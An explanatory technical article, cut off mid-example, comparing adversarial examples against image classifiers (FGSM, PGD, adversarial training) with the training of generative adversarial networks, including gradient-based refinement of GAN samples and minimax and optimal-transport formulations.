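# Adversarial examples and the training of generative adversarial networks

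## What are adversarial examples and GANs, and why are they confused?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed within a stated limit so that a trained neural network gives a wrong answer on it. The change is usually too slight for a person to notice. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates whether an item is real or generated. Training pushes the generator towards output that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real data.

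The paper that named adversarial examples appeared in December 2013, and the GAN paper followed in June 2014. Ian Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, co-wrote both. Both ideas also rely on the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input.

### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns a class. For an image, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one per pixel or colour channel. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, is a list of 784 numbers. A neural network passes the list through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$, and its last layer gives a probability for every class. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so it is about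 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and about 3 when it is 0.05.

Training normally uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the derivative with respect to every pixel, with the weights held fixed. These derivatives form the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.

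### Attacks within a budget

Let $f$ be a classifier that labels $x$ correctly as $y$. An adversarial example is then an input $x + \delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The max norm ($L_\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets every pixel change by up to 8. The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Both norms are only rough measures of whether the changed image looks the same to a person.

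The first attack, described by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set no fixed limit on the size of the change. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a wrong class of their choosing. Solving that exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. It worked on every image they tried. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network classified all the altered pictures they printed as ostriches. Random noise is far weaker. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but the network still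 classified about half of them correctly.

The same paper gives a way to bound how much a perturbation can change a network's output. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, and multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. A small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't show that they exist. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues list for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to roughly 800,000, which is too large to rule them out.

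L-BFGS is slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a small change $\eta$, the loss rises by about the dot product of $\eta$ with the input gradient. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, that product is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

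$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that small changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave almost linearly and have very many inputs. Suppose a linear model has 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01. Moving every input by 0.007 along the sign of its weight shifts the output by 10.5. Moving every input by 0.007 in a random direction shifts it by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. In the paper's experiments, changes of 0.007 per input, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, changes of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

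One long step is only as good as the straight-line approximation behind it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many short ones, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), and pulled the result back inside the budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this loop as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name that stuck:

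$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, the projection is clipping. For example, if a pixel started at 100 with a budget of 8 and the steps have moved it to 110, it goes back to 108. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss. FGSM is the case of one step with $\alpha = \epsilon$.

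Mądry and colleagues also started the attack from random points inside the allowed region. They did this 100,000 times for each of five sample images, and the final losses clustered tightly. Based on this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Szegedy and colleagues tried it first, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set of a small MNIST network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. FGSM made the procedure much less computationally demanding. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version, and recomputed the attack against the current weights throughout training. The error on FGSM examples fell from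 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and wrote the procedure as a min-max problem, in which the weights minimise a loss that the attack maximises. Their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks in their tests. A network that keeps its answers under attack is called a robust classifier, but only for a particular budget, since resistance to changes of 8 per pixel does not guarantee resistance to changes of 16.

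### The GAN game

A generator $G$ starts from noise. It takes a random vector $z$, usually from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and turns it into a data point $G(z)$. Feeding it many random vectors yields a whole distribution of outputs, written $p_g$, and the aim is to make $p_g$ match the distribution of real data, $p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator $D$ takes a data point and returns a single number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the point is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two against each other through one value function:

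$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first average is over real data from $p_{\text{data}}$, and the second is over noise vectors from their own distribution, $p_z$. The first term is high when $D$ assigns scores near 1 to real data, and the second is high when $D$ assigns scores near 0 to generated data. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it.

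1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and run them through the generator to get fakes. Draw an equally large batch of real data.
2. Move the discriminator's weights one step up the gradient of $V$. (The algorithm allows several such steps per round; the 2014 experiments used one.)
3. Draw fresh noise and make new fakes.
4. Hold the discriminator still, and move the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowers $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$.

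The fourth step requires the discriminator's input gradient, which measures how the score would change if the generator's output changed. Backpropagation computes this gradient by working back through the discriminator to its input, then continues into the generator to compute how the generator's weights should change.

In practice, the fourth step works badly early in training because the fakes are poor, $D$ rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1-D)$ flattens. The generator is therefore trained to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. When $D$ gives a fake a score of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's output before conversion to a probability has size 0.01 under the original objective and 0.99 under the replacement.

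The ideal result takes a few lines. Fix the generator and consider a single point $x$. The discriminator's output there should maximise $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D + p_g(x)\log(1-D)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)} .$$

Where real data are three times as dense as generated data, the best discriminator $D^*$ outputs 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives the quantity the generator minimizes, which is $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, where $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere and even the best discriminator can only guess.

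In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS, one reviewer of *Generative Adversarial Nets* objected that the proof of convergence holds only if one can optimise freely over all functions, and so has no bearing on realistic cases. The team replied that the proof was meant to show that the criterion is sensible, and in the final paper they concede that the proofs do not cover networks with a limited set of weights. Another gap in the theory matters more for the comparison with attacks. The formula for $D^*$ covers only points that real or generated data can reach. Elsewhere, the theory does not specify the discriminator's output, but a real network still returns a score, possibly a high one.

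### One adjective, several adversaries

"Adversarial" was in use well before either paper. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the security side of machine learning, dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, got past linear spam filters with a few well-chosen changes to an email's text. The adversary in that work was a spammer. Szegedy and colleagues adopted the word for a study of how networks behave, which involved no such person. Many later papers seem to have missed the older work, a complaint that *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) shares with earlier surveys.

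In an attack, the adversary is whoever makes the misleading input, but in the introduction of the GAN paper by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, it is the discriminator, the network that the inputs are meant to mislead. The paper's well-known comparison of the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police blurs this distinction, because a counterfeiter is much more like a spammer than a policeman is. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) attributed the name to game theory and added that GANs could equally be called cooperative, because the generator uses the discriminator's estimates to improve. One of the NIPS reviewers also applied "adversarial" to predictability minimisation, a method Schmidhuber published in 1992, in which one network predicts the hidden units of another and those units learn to be unpredictable.

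The term "adversarial training" causes the same confusion. People who work on attacks use it for training on adversarial examples, while people who work on GANs have often used it for the alternating updates of generator and discriminator. For example, NIPS 2016 had a workshop on adversarial training with an invited talk on how to train a GAN, and Duvenaud titled his GAN lecture in *CSC412*, a University of Toronto course, "Adversarial Training". A plainer name for the second procedure is GAN training. The distinction matters because adversarial training produces a classifier, with the attacks as by-products, while GAN training is a way to obtain a generator.

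### A paragraph from 2014

The June 2014 preprint of the GAN paper does not mention adversarial examples. The conference version, from December of that year, adds a paragraph at the end of the related work section, which begins by noting that people had sometimes confused GANs with adversarial examples. None of the three reviewers raised the subject in the published reviews, so the GAN team may have been responding to readers of the preprint.

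Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from GANs in three ways. Adversarial examples come from gradient-based optimisation applied directly to a classifier's input, whereas GAN training optimises the weights of a generator. The aim is to find inputs that are similar to the data but misclassified. They describe adversarial examples as mainly a tool for analysis, not a way to train a generative model. The examples show that networks can confidently put two images into different classes when a person can see no difference between them.

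All of this is correct, but GANs and adversarial examples are still related. Shortly before this passage, "Generative Adversarial Nets" compares GANs with predictability minimisation and says that one network in a GAN attempts to "choose an input that the other network does not know how to process", which would also serve as a definition of an adversarial attack.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" itself links the two ideas. It says adversarial examples suggest that GAN training could be inefficient, since a modern network can be made to recognise a class confidently "without emulating any of the human-perceptible attributes of that class". For example, AlexNet classified an altered picture as an ostrich although nothing about the picture had become more like an ostrich. A discriminator is a classifier with two classes, and Goodfellow notes that it trains on the standard cross-entropy loss. If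 classifiers have blind spots, discriminators probably have them too. The generator has no direct access to the real data and learns about them only through the discriminator's gradient. When that gradient leads to a blind spot instead of a better picture, the generator has no other information to correct it. The discriminator then has to learn to reject the new bad images, the generator moves to the next blind spot, and rounds of training pass without better images.

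Support for part of this came within weeks, in an appendix to the FGSM paper on "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would not assign to any class. These are arguably closer to the generator's situation than adversarial examples are, because a generator starts from noise and not from a correctly classified photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier, which assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases. On CIFAR-10, they added to the noise one gradient step towards a chosen class. The classifier then gave that class as its answer 75.3% of the time on average, though the images were still not pictures of the class. They could also train a network never to accept plain Gaussian noise, but it still accepted noise with a gradient step added. If discriminators behave the same way, learning to reject earlier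 fakes gives them little protection against new ones found by following the gradient.

These were classifiers of digits and objects, with their weights fixed during the attack. A discriminator's weights change every round, and it trains on the fakes that have just raised its score. The generator is also less free than an attacker, since one set of weights has to produce all of its outputs. Either difference could be enough to make the worry unfounded, and the 2014 paragraph includes no experiment to test this. Goodfellow still took the worry seriously two years later, when he recommended in his tutorial training the discriminator towards a target of 0.9 instead of 1 on real data. One of his reasons was that this makes classifiers less vulnerable to adversarial examples, so it should help the discriminator learn more efficiently to resist attack by the generator.

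The worry can be tested. If it is correct, direct attacks on a trained discriminator's input should find inputs that score as real but look like nothing. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the scores should rise while the pictures stay the same or get worse. Making the discriminator resist small perturbations should speed up GAN training or improve its results, since fewer rounds would go to closing blind spots. It would count against the worry if only images that people also find convincing scored high, or if hardening the discriminator made no difference.

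## Do an attack and a generator follow the same gradient?

Attacking a discriminator and training a generator both start from the discriminator's input gradient, with the discriminator's weights fixed. An attack applies that gradient directly to the pixels, while GAN training passes it back through the generator to update its weights. As a result, a training step usually moves the image in a different direction than an attack would.

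### The chain rule

Write $s(x)$ for the discriminator's score before conversion to a probability, also called the logit. The simplest attack moves the image a small step along the input gradient:

$$\Delta x = \alpha \, \nabla_x s(x).$$

FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each component, which suits a max-norm budget.

The generator's update also needs its Jacobian $J_\theta(z)$, a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes with that weight. For an image $x = G_\theta(z)$, the chain rule gives

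$$\nabla_\theta \, s(G_\theta(z)) = J_\theta(z)^\top \, \nabla_x s(x).$$

A weight's effect on the score is therefore a sum over pixels: how much the weight changes the pixel, times how much the pixel changes the score. A training step averages this over many noise vectors $z'$ and moves the weights by $\eta$ times the average. But new weights change every image the generator can produce. For a small step, the image from $z$ moves by about

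$$\Delta G_\theta(z) \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[K(z,z') \, \nabla_x s(G_\theta(z'))\big], \qquad K(z,z') = J_\theta(z)\, J_\theta(z')^\top .$$

$K$ is the generator's neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change made for the image from $z'$ also moves the image from $z$. *Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models* (Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues, 2023) derives this equation and describes the generator as smoothing the discriminator's gradient field. An attacked image moves along its own gradient, while a generated image moves along a weighted mixture of the gradients at all the generated images.

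*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) contains an earlier version of this derivation. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026), whose title uses "adversarial training" to mean GAN training, extends the same calculation beyond images to networks that solve differential equations. In that paper, the generator is trained against three frozen discriminators, one for each kind of constraint, and its update is the sum of three transposed-Jacobian terms.

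The equation is idealised because it assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps. The kernel also changes as the weights change. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) avoids this complication by assuming an infinitely wide generator, whose kernel stays fixed.

The usual generator loss raises $\log D$ instead of $s$. This multiplies the gradient at each image by $1 - D(x)$, so images with low scores get more weight in the average, but the direction of each image's gradient stays the same.

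### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and the discriminator's score is $3x_1 + 4x_2$. The input gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, with length 5. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 moves the image by $(0.06, 0.08)$, which raises the score by $0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5$, the largest increase possible within that budget.

Now let the generator be $G(z) = (\theta z, 0)$, with a single weight $\theta$. The second pixel of its images is always zero, so it can move them only along the first axis. If $z = 1$, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 moves the image as far as the attack did but gains only 0.3.

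If $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, the generator's two images are at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ on the first axis, with scores $3\theta$ and $-3\theta$. The mean score is zero for every $\theta$, so a generator that maximises the mean score has a gradient of zero and $\theta$ does not change. An attacker could still raise either image's score by 0.5. The generator cannot raise both scores at once because the kernel between the two images equals $-1$ on the first axis, so any change of $\theta$ that moves one image to the right moves the other equally far to the left.

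With the usual loss, the generator does move, but not as an attacker would. At $\theta = 1$ the scores are 3 and $-3$, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss gives the low-scoring image about twenty times the weight of the other. Training therefore lowers $\theta$, which moves the image at $+1$ left, against its own gradient, and lowers its score.

All of this happens because the generator has too few weights. With four weights, $G(z) = (\theta z + b, \, \varphi z + c)$, the kernel between the two images is zero, and each image moves along $(3, 4)$, as it does under attack. A real generator has millions of weights, but it also has to turn an unlimited number of noise vectors into images, so its images remain coupled to some degree.

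### Why small changes add up

A two-pixel example understates how strong an attack can be, because the effect grows with the number of inputs. In the linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM paper, changing each input by up to $\epsilon$ can shift a linear score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of their weights.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 per input, the shift is

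$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96,$$

enough to take a discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.72. At 64 by 64 pixels, with weights of the same size, the attack's shift would be nearly 3.9. The argument does depend on that last condition, since the total would stop growing if the weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs.

The clearest evidence comes from a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%, though a person would not readily connect the added pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. So neither depth nor nonlinearity is necessary for adversarial examples. The evidence for deep networks is more indirect, namely that attacks which treat them as linear work well. Random noise is a weak attack, and training on it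 is also a poor defence. A network they trained with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, far more than after adversarial training.

A discriminator takes in as many pixels as a classifier, so the same sum applies to its score. Attacking it means choosing 3,072 signs separately for each image. A generator could change the score as much only if its shared weights could produce the right pattern of signs on every image. The kernel determines how close they can come to doing so.

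### A generator with no weights

In the limiting case, the kernel is the identity between an image and itself and zero between different images. The generator then has no effect on how the samples move, and Franceschi and colleagues point out that it can be removed. Their proof of concept, "Discriminator Flow", starts with samples of noise and moves each one directly along the gradient of a discriminator that separates the current samples from real data. Each step is an attack step on the pixels, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

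What still separates this from an ordinary attack is that the discriminator depends on where the samples are now. If it is ideal, the formula for $D^*$ makes its logit the logarithm of $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so that

$$\nabla_x s(x) = \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \nabla_x \log p_g(x).$$

A sample following this gradient moves towards regions where real data are denser and away from regions where generated samples are dense. As samples arrive in a region, $p_g$ rises there and the gradient towards it weakens. A frozen classifier doesn't correct for this, so its score for a class can keep rising however many altered images end up in the same region.

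In *MonoFlow*'s (2023) general interpretation of GAN training, the discriminator's update estimates the direction in which samples should move, and the generator's update teaches the generator to produce the moved samples. This interpretation does not cover variants such as the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator estimates something other than the density ratio. *The equivalence between Stein variational gradient descent and black-box variational inference* (2020) includes the filter that *MonoFlow* leaves out. For the original game with an ideal discriminator, it argues that the updates move the generated distribution downhill on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and that the generator's kernel determines which direction is steepest.

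### Refining finished samples

People normally discard the discriminator after GAN training. Several methods keep it and use its gradient to change images one at a time, with the weights of both networks fixed. An attack has the same set-up, but these methods improve the images.

Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, looked for a point $x$ close to a generated image $y$ that minimises

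$$\|x - y\|_2 - \tfrac{1}{k}\, s(x),$$

where $k$ is an estimate of the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues minimised the same kind of sum. When Tanaka applied the method to pixels, the result looked like the meaningless noise of an adversarial perturbation. He then applied it to the latent vector, the noise vector $z$ from which the generator makes the image, and the images kept their shapes and became cleaner.

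Moving the latent vector also filters the gradient. The image moves by $J_z J_z^\top \nabla_x s$, where $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the image with respect to $z$. Each image has its own latent vector, so images can't cancel each other's movements as they did in the two-pixel example, but they can still move only in directions the generator can produce.

Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, start from the density ratio. If $e^{s(x)}$ equals $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$, then weighting the generator's images by $e^{s(x)}$ gives back the real distribution. Their method, discriminator-driven latent sampling, draws latent vectors with those weights by repeating a noisy gradient step:

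$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\, \nabla_z \big[\log p_z(z_i) + s(G(z_i))\big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\; n_i .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a step size, initially 0.01, not a perturbation budget. The term in $s$ raises the score, the term in $\log p_z$ keeps the latent vector in the range on which the generator trained, and the Gaussian noise $n_i$ keeps the samples from all converging on the same maximum. Che and colleagues prove that the method samples from the real distribution if the discriminator is ideal and the generator can already produce every kind of real image. The method can't add kinds of image that are missing from the generator's output, although adding a little noise to the output helps when the generator's images are close to the missing ones.

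Discriminator gradient flow, described in *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow* (Ansari, Ang and Soh, 2020), also moves latent vectors, but for only 25 steps of size 0.1. It follows the gradient of a chosen measure of difference between the generated and real distributions. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure and without the optional noise, each step is $z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z s(G(z))$, which is gradient ascent on the discriminator's score. Even this simple version lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of one CIFAR-10 model from 20.94 to 15.47. FID compares features that a pretrained classifier computes for real and generated images, and lower is better.

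| Method | Steps | CIFAR-10 model | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | 20 | SN-DCGAN | 7.45 → 7.97 | 20.74 → 15.78 |
| Ansari and colleagues | 25 | SN-DCGAN | 7.38 → 8.14 | 20.90 → 15.30 |
| Ansari and colleagues | 25 | SN-ResNet-GAN | 8.38 → 9.35 | 14.10 → 9.62 |
| Che and colleagues | up to 1,000 | SN-GAN | 8.22 → 9.09 | 21.7 → 15.42 |

The last two rows appear to concern the same published generator, but its starting FID is 14.10 in one paper and 21.7 in the other, so mainly the changes within each row are informative. Che and colleagues also raised the Inception Score of an ImageNet model from 36.8 to 40.2. None of these methods follows the gradient of the classifier used to compute FID and Inception Score, so the gains are not just increases in the discriminator's own score.

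In *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019) apply the gradient at a chosen layer of the generator. Steps on the output pixels made local changes, while steps on the latent vector altered the whole image. They preferred a middle layer, where up to 50 steps of size 0.1 improved FID on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. They also retrain the discriminator with the refined images labelled as fake.

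### Why the images improve

Tanaka's comparison keeps the discriminator the same and changes only what the gradient can update, so restricting the updates to the generator's own directions must account for much of the difference. Ansari and colleagues similarly found that refining pixels directly produced artifacts. Both findings rely on visual inspection of sample images, but they agree.

Moving generated samples directly can improve them. On a toy set of 25 clusters in the plane, Ansari and colleagues moved the generated points themselves, and the share within four standard deviations of a cluster centre rose from 26.5% to 89.5%. Images differ from these points mainly in having far more dimensions, and the linear explanation would predict that thousands of tiny pixel changes can together raise the score without improving the picture. If a generator makes a 3,072-number image from a latent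 vector of 128 numbers, small changes to the vector can move the image in at most 128 independent directions. If those directions were random, the best step of a given Euclidean length would gain only about a fifth as much as an unrestricted attack, since $\sqrt{128/3072} \approx 0.2$. In a trained generator, they are the ways its images differ from one another, so the noise-like part of the gain should mostly disappear while changes of shape or colour remain.

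What the discriminator trained on matters as well. Liu and colleagues refined generated MNIST digits with the ordinary discriminator, and the steps failed to remove small artifacts and added noise. After they retrained the discriminator on refined images, the same procedure gave more realistic digits. They call the retraining a form of adversarial training, which seems fair, because the refined images are inputs that raised the score without deserving to. (Gradient steps on an adversarially trained object classifier can produce recognisable images too.)

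Ansari and colleagues found something similar when they used a GAN's discriminator to refine images from a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, the FID worsened slightly, from 150.5 to 151.8. They then corrected the score with a copy of the discriminator fine-tuned to distinguish the GAN's images from the autoencoder's, and the FID fell to 130.1. The discriminator's score is a usable estimate of $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$ only near fakes like those it was trained on. An object classifier has no such region, because all its training images are real and nothing in its loss lowers the score of an ostrich that looks wrong.

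The estimate also goes out of date as the images move, because $p_g$ changes while the discriminator stays frozen. Ansari and colleagues warn that this could hurt longer runs, and that too many steps may change an image's colour or orientation. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping once an image reaches the median score of real images, at least where quality matters more than variety. Tanaka dropped the distance penalty and only raised the score on two toy datasets, one of clusters and one of a spiral. The points bunched too tightly around the cluster centres and left much of the spiral uncovered.

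## Are the two minimax games the same?

In adversarial training and in GAN training, one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

and the GAN objective is $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$. The formulas have the same shape, but the roles are swapped. In adversarial training the network under attack moves first and the attacker responds. In a GAN the generator moves first and the discriminator, which is the network under attack, responds.

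The swap is easier to see in terms of the loss of the judge, meaning the classifier or discriminator whose score the other player tries to influence. $V$ is minus the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, so a generator that lowers $V$ raises that loss. With $\ell$ for the judge's loss, the two problems are

$$\min_{\text{judge}} \max_{\text{attacker}} \ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\text{generator}} \min_{\text{judge}} \ell .$$

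| | Adversarial training | GAN training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first | Classifier | Generator |
| Responds | Attacker | Discriminator |
| What the attacker or generator controls | A separate change to each image | One set of weights that makes every image |
| What limits it | The budget $\epsilon$ and the true label | What the network can represent |
| Network kept at the end | Classifier | Generator |
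| Ideal solution | The lowest possible worst-case loss | $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, with $D = 1/2$ everywhere |

In both cases, the network that people keep is the one that moves first.

The attacker has no memory. PGD starts again from the original image, or from a random point near it, each time that image comes up in training, and the perturbation is of no further use after the classifier's update. A generator carries its weights from round to round, along with whatever it has learned from earlier discriminators. (Some attackers do train a generator to make their perturbations, as in Adversarial Example Games.)

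An attacked image is assumed to keep its true label because the attack can change its pixels only slightly, and a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A generated image has no original to stay close to, and its label is always "fake".

### Choosing a distribution

Averaging the loss over attacked images is the same as averaging it over a new distribution of images, so we can describe the attacker as choosing that distribution, as a generator does. The attacker's budget must then limit the distance between the new distribution and the original one.

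The right distance is the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. If each distribution is a pile of sand, then in each way of rearranging one pile into the other, some grain travels furthest. $W_\infty$ is the smallest that this furthest distance can be. The 1-Wasserstein distance, which the Wasserstein GAN uses, averages over the grains instead. If one image in a hundred moves by 10 and the rest stay put, the average distance is 0.1, but the furthest is 10.

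Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (NIPS 2017), compared an attacker who moves each image by up to $\epsilon$ with one who may choose any distribution within $p$-Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the data. The second attacker is always at least as strong, because it can also move every image by at most $\epsilon$. At $p = \infty$ the two are equally strong. For smaller $p$, the second attacker can move the images that most easily fool the network further and move others less. In their MNIST tests, ordinary adversarial training with an iterative attack still gave a lower error under this second kind of attack than any other method they tried, including their own algorithm for training against it, possibly because that algorithm had not found the worst distributions.

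*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proved the equality for attackers who may also move points at random, with the $W_\infty$ limit applied to each class separately. In this version, the attacker who chooses a distribution draws a new image from the altered class, not tied to any particular original. This doesn't change the result, because the loss depends only on the image and its label. In principle, a generator that made images class by class could therefore replace the attacker exactly, provided that each class it produced stayed within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) reached the same equivalence using a transport cost that is zero for a move within the budget and infinite for a longer move or a change of label.

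A GAN can be described as a classification problem with two classes, real and fake, in which the generator controls the whole distribution of the fake class and can't change the real one. In adversarial training, the attacker can alter every class, but only slightly. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that, for two classes and a loss that counts errors, the lowest error a classifier can guarantee under attack equals the error of the best possible classifier on some pair of altered classes that the attacker is allowed to produce. The attacker therefore tries to make the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible, much as a generator does with real and fake data.

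For example, put one class at 0 on a line and the other at 1. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can bring the classes no closer than 0.4 and 0.6, and a boundary at 0.5 makes no errors. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move both classes to 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guess. A generator that starts at 1, with the real data at 0, moves all the way to 0, and the discriminator can also do no better than guess.

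*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (September 2026) comes closer to a generator by replacing the separate attacks with a search for a single map that sends every training sample to its adversarial version. It also replaces the hard budget with a penalty on distance. The map still takes a real sample, whereas a generator takes noise, and gradient ascent can compute it for each sample separately.

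### What the shared form leaves out

The shared form proves that an attacker who perturbs images one at a time can do as well as one who chooses a whole distribution, but not that attackers and generators choose similar distributions. Against a fixed classifier or discriminator, each maximises an average, so each does best by moving each bit of probability to the best point within its reach. For an attacker, that point lies within $\epsilon$ of the original image, so the attacked images stay nearly as varied as the originals. A generator without such a limit could put all its probability on the single image that the discriminator scores highest.

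Generators often produce only a few kinds of output, a failure called mode collapse. Only the discriminator's continued updates counteract it. An attacker's outputs stay varied even if the classifier never changes, because the perturbation budget keeps each one close to a different original input.

The distributions open to an attacker also form a convex set: any mixture of two permitted distributions is permitted. The distributions that a generator of fixed size can produce usually do not, because averaging the weights of two generators does not average their output distributions. A larger generator can avoid this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes how to combine several generators into one by using part of the noise vector to select among them.

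The shared form also doesn't determine how either player finds its distribution. According to Meunier and colleagues, computing the attacker's best response exactly is usually NP-hard, and PGD only approximates it.

### Does the order of moves matter?

Swapping the two objectives can change the outcome because the player who moves second generally has an advantage. A classifier that commits first can end up with a higher loss than one that responds to a fixed attack. The order does not matter if the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

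In a small example from Meunier and colleagues, half the data are negatives at 0 on a line, and the other half are positives split evenly between $-1$ and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1, and the classifier has two rules to choose from. Rule A labels points to the left of $-1/2$ as positive, and rule B labels points to the right of $1/2$ as positive.

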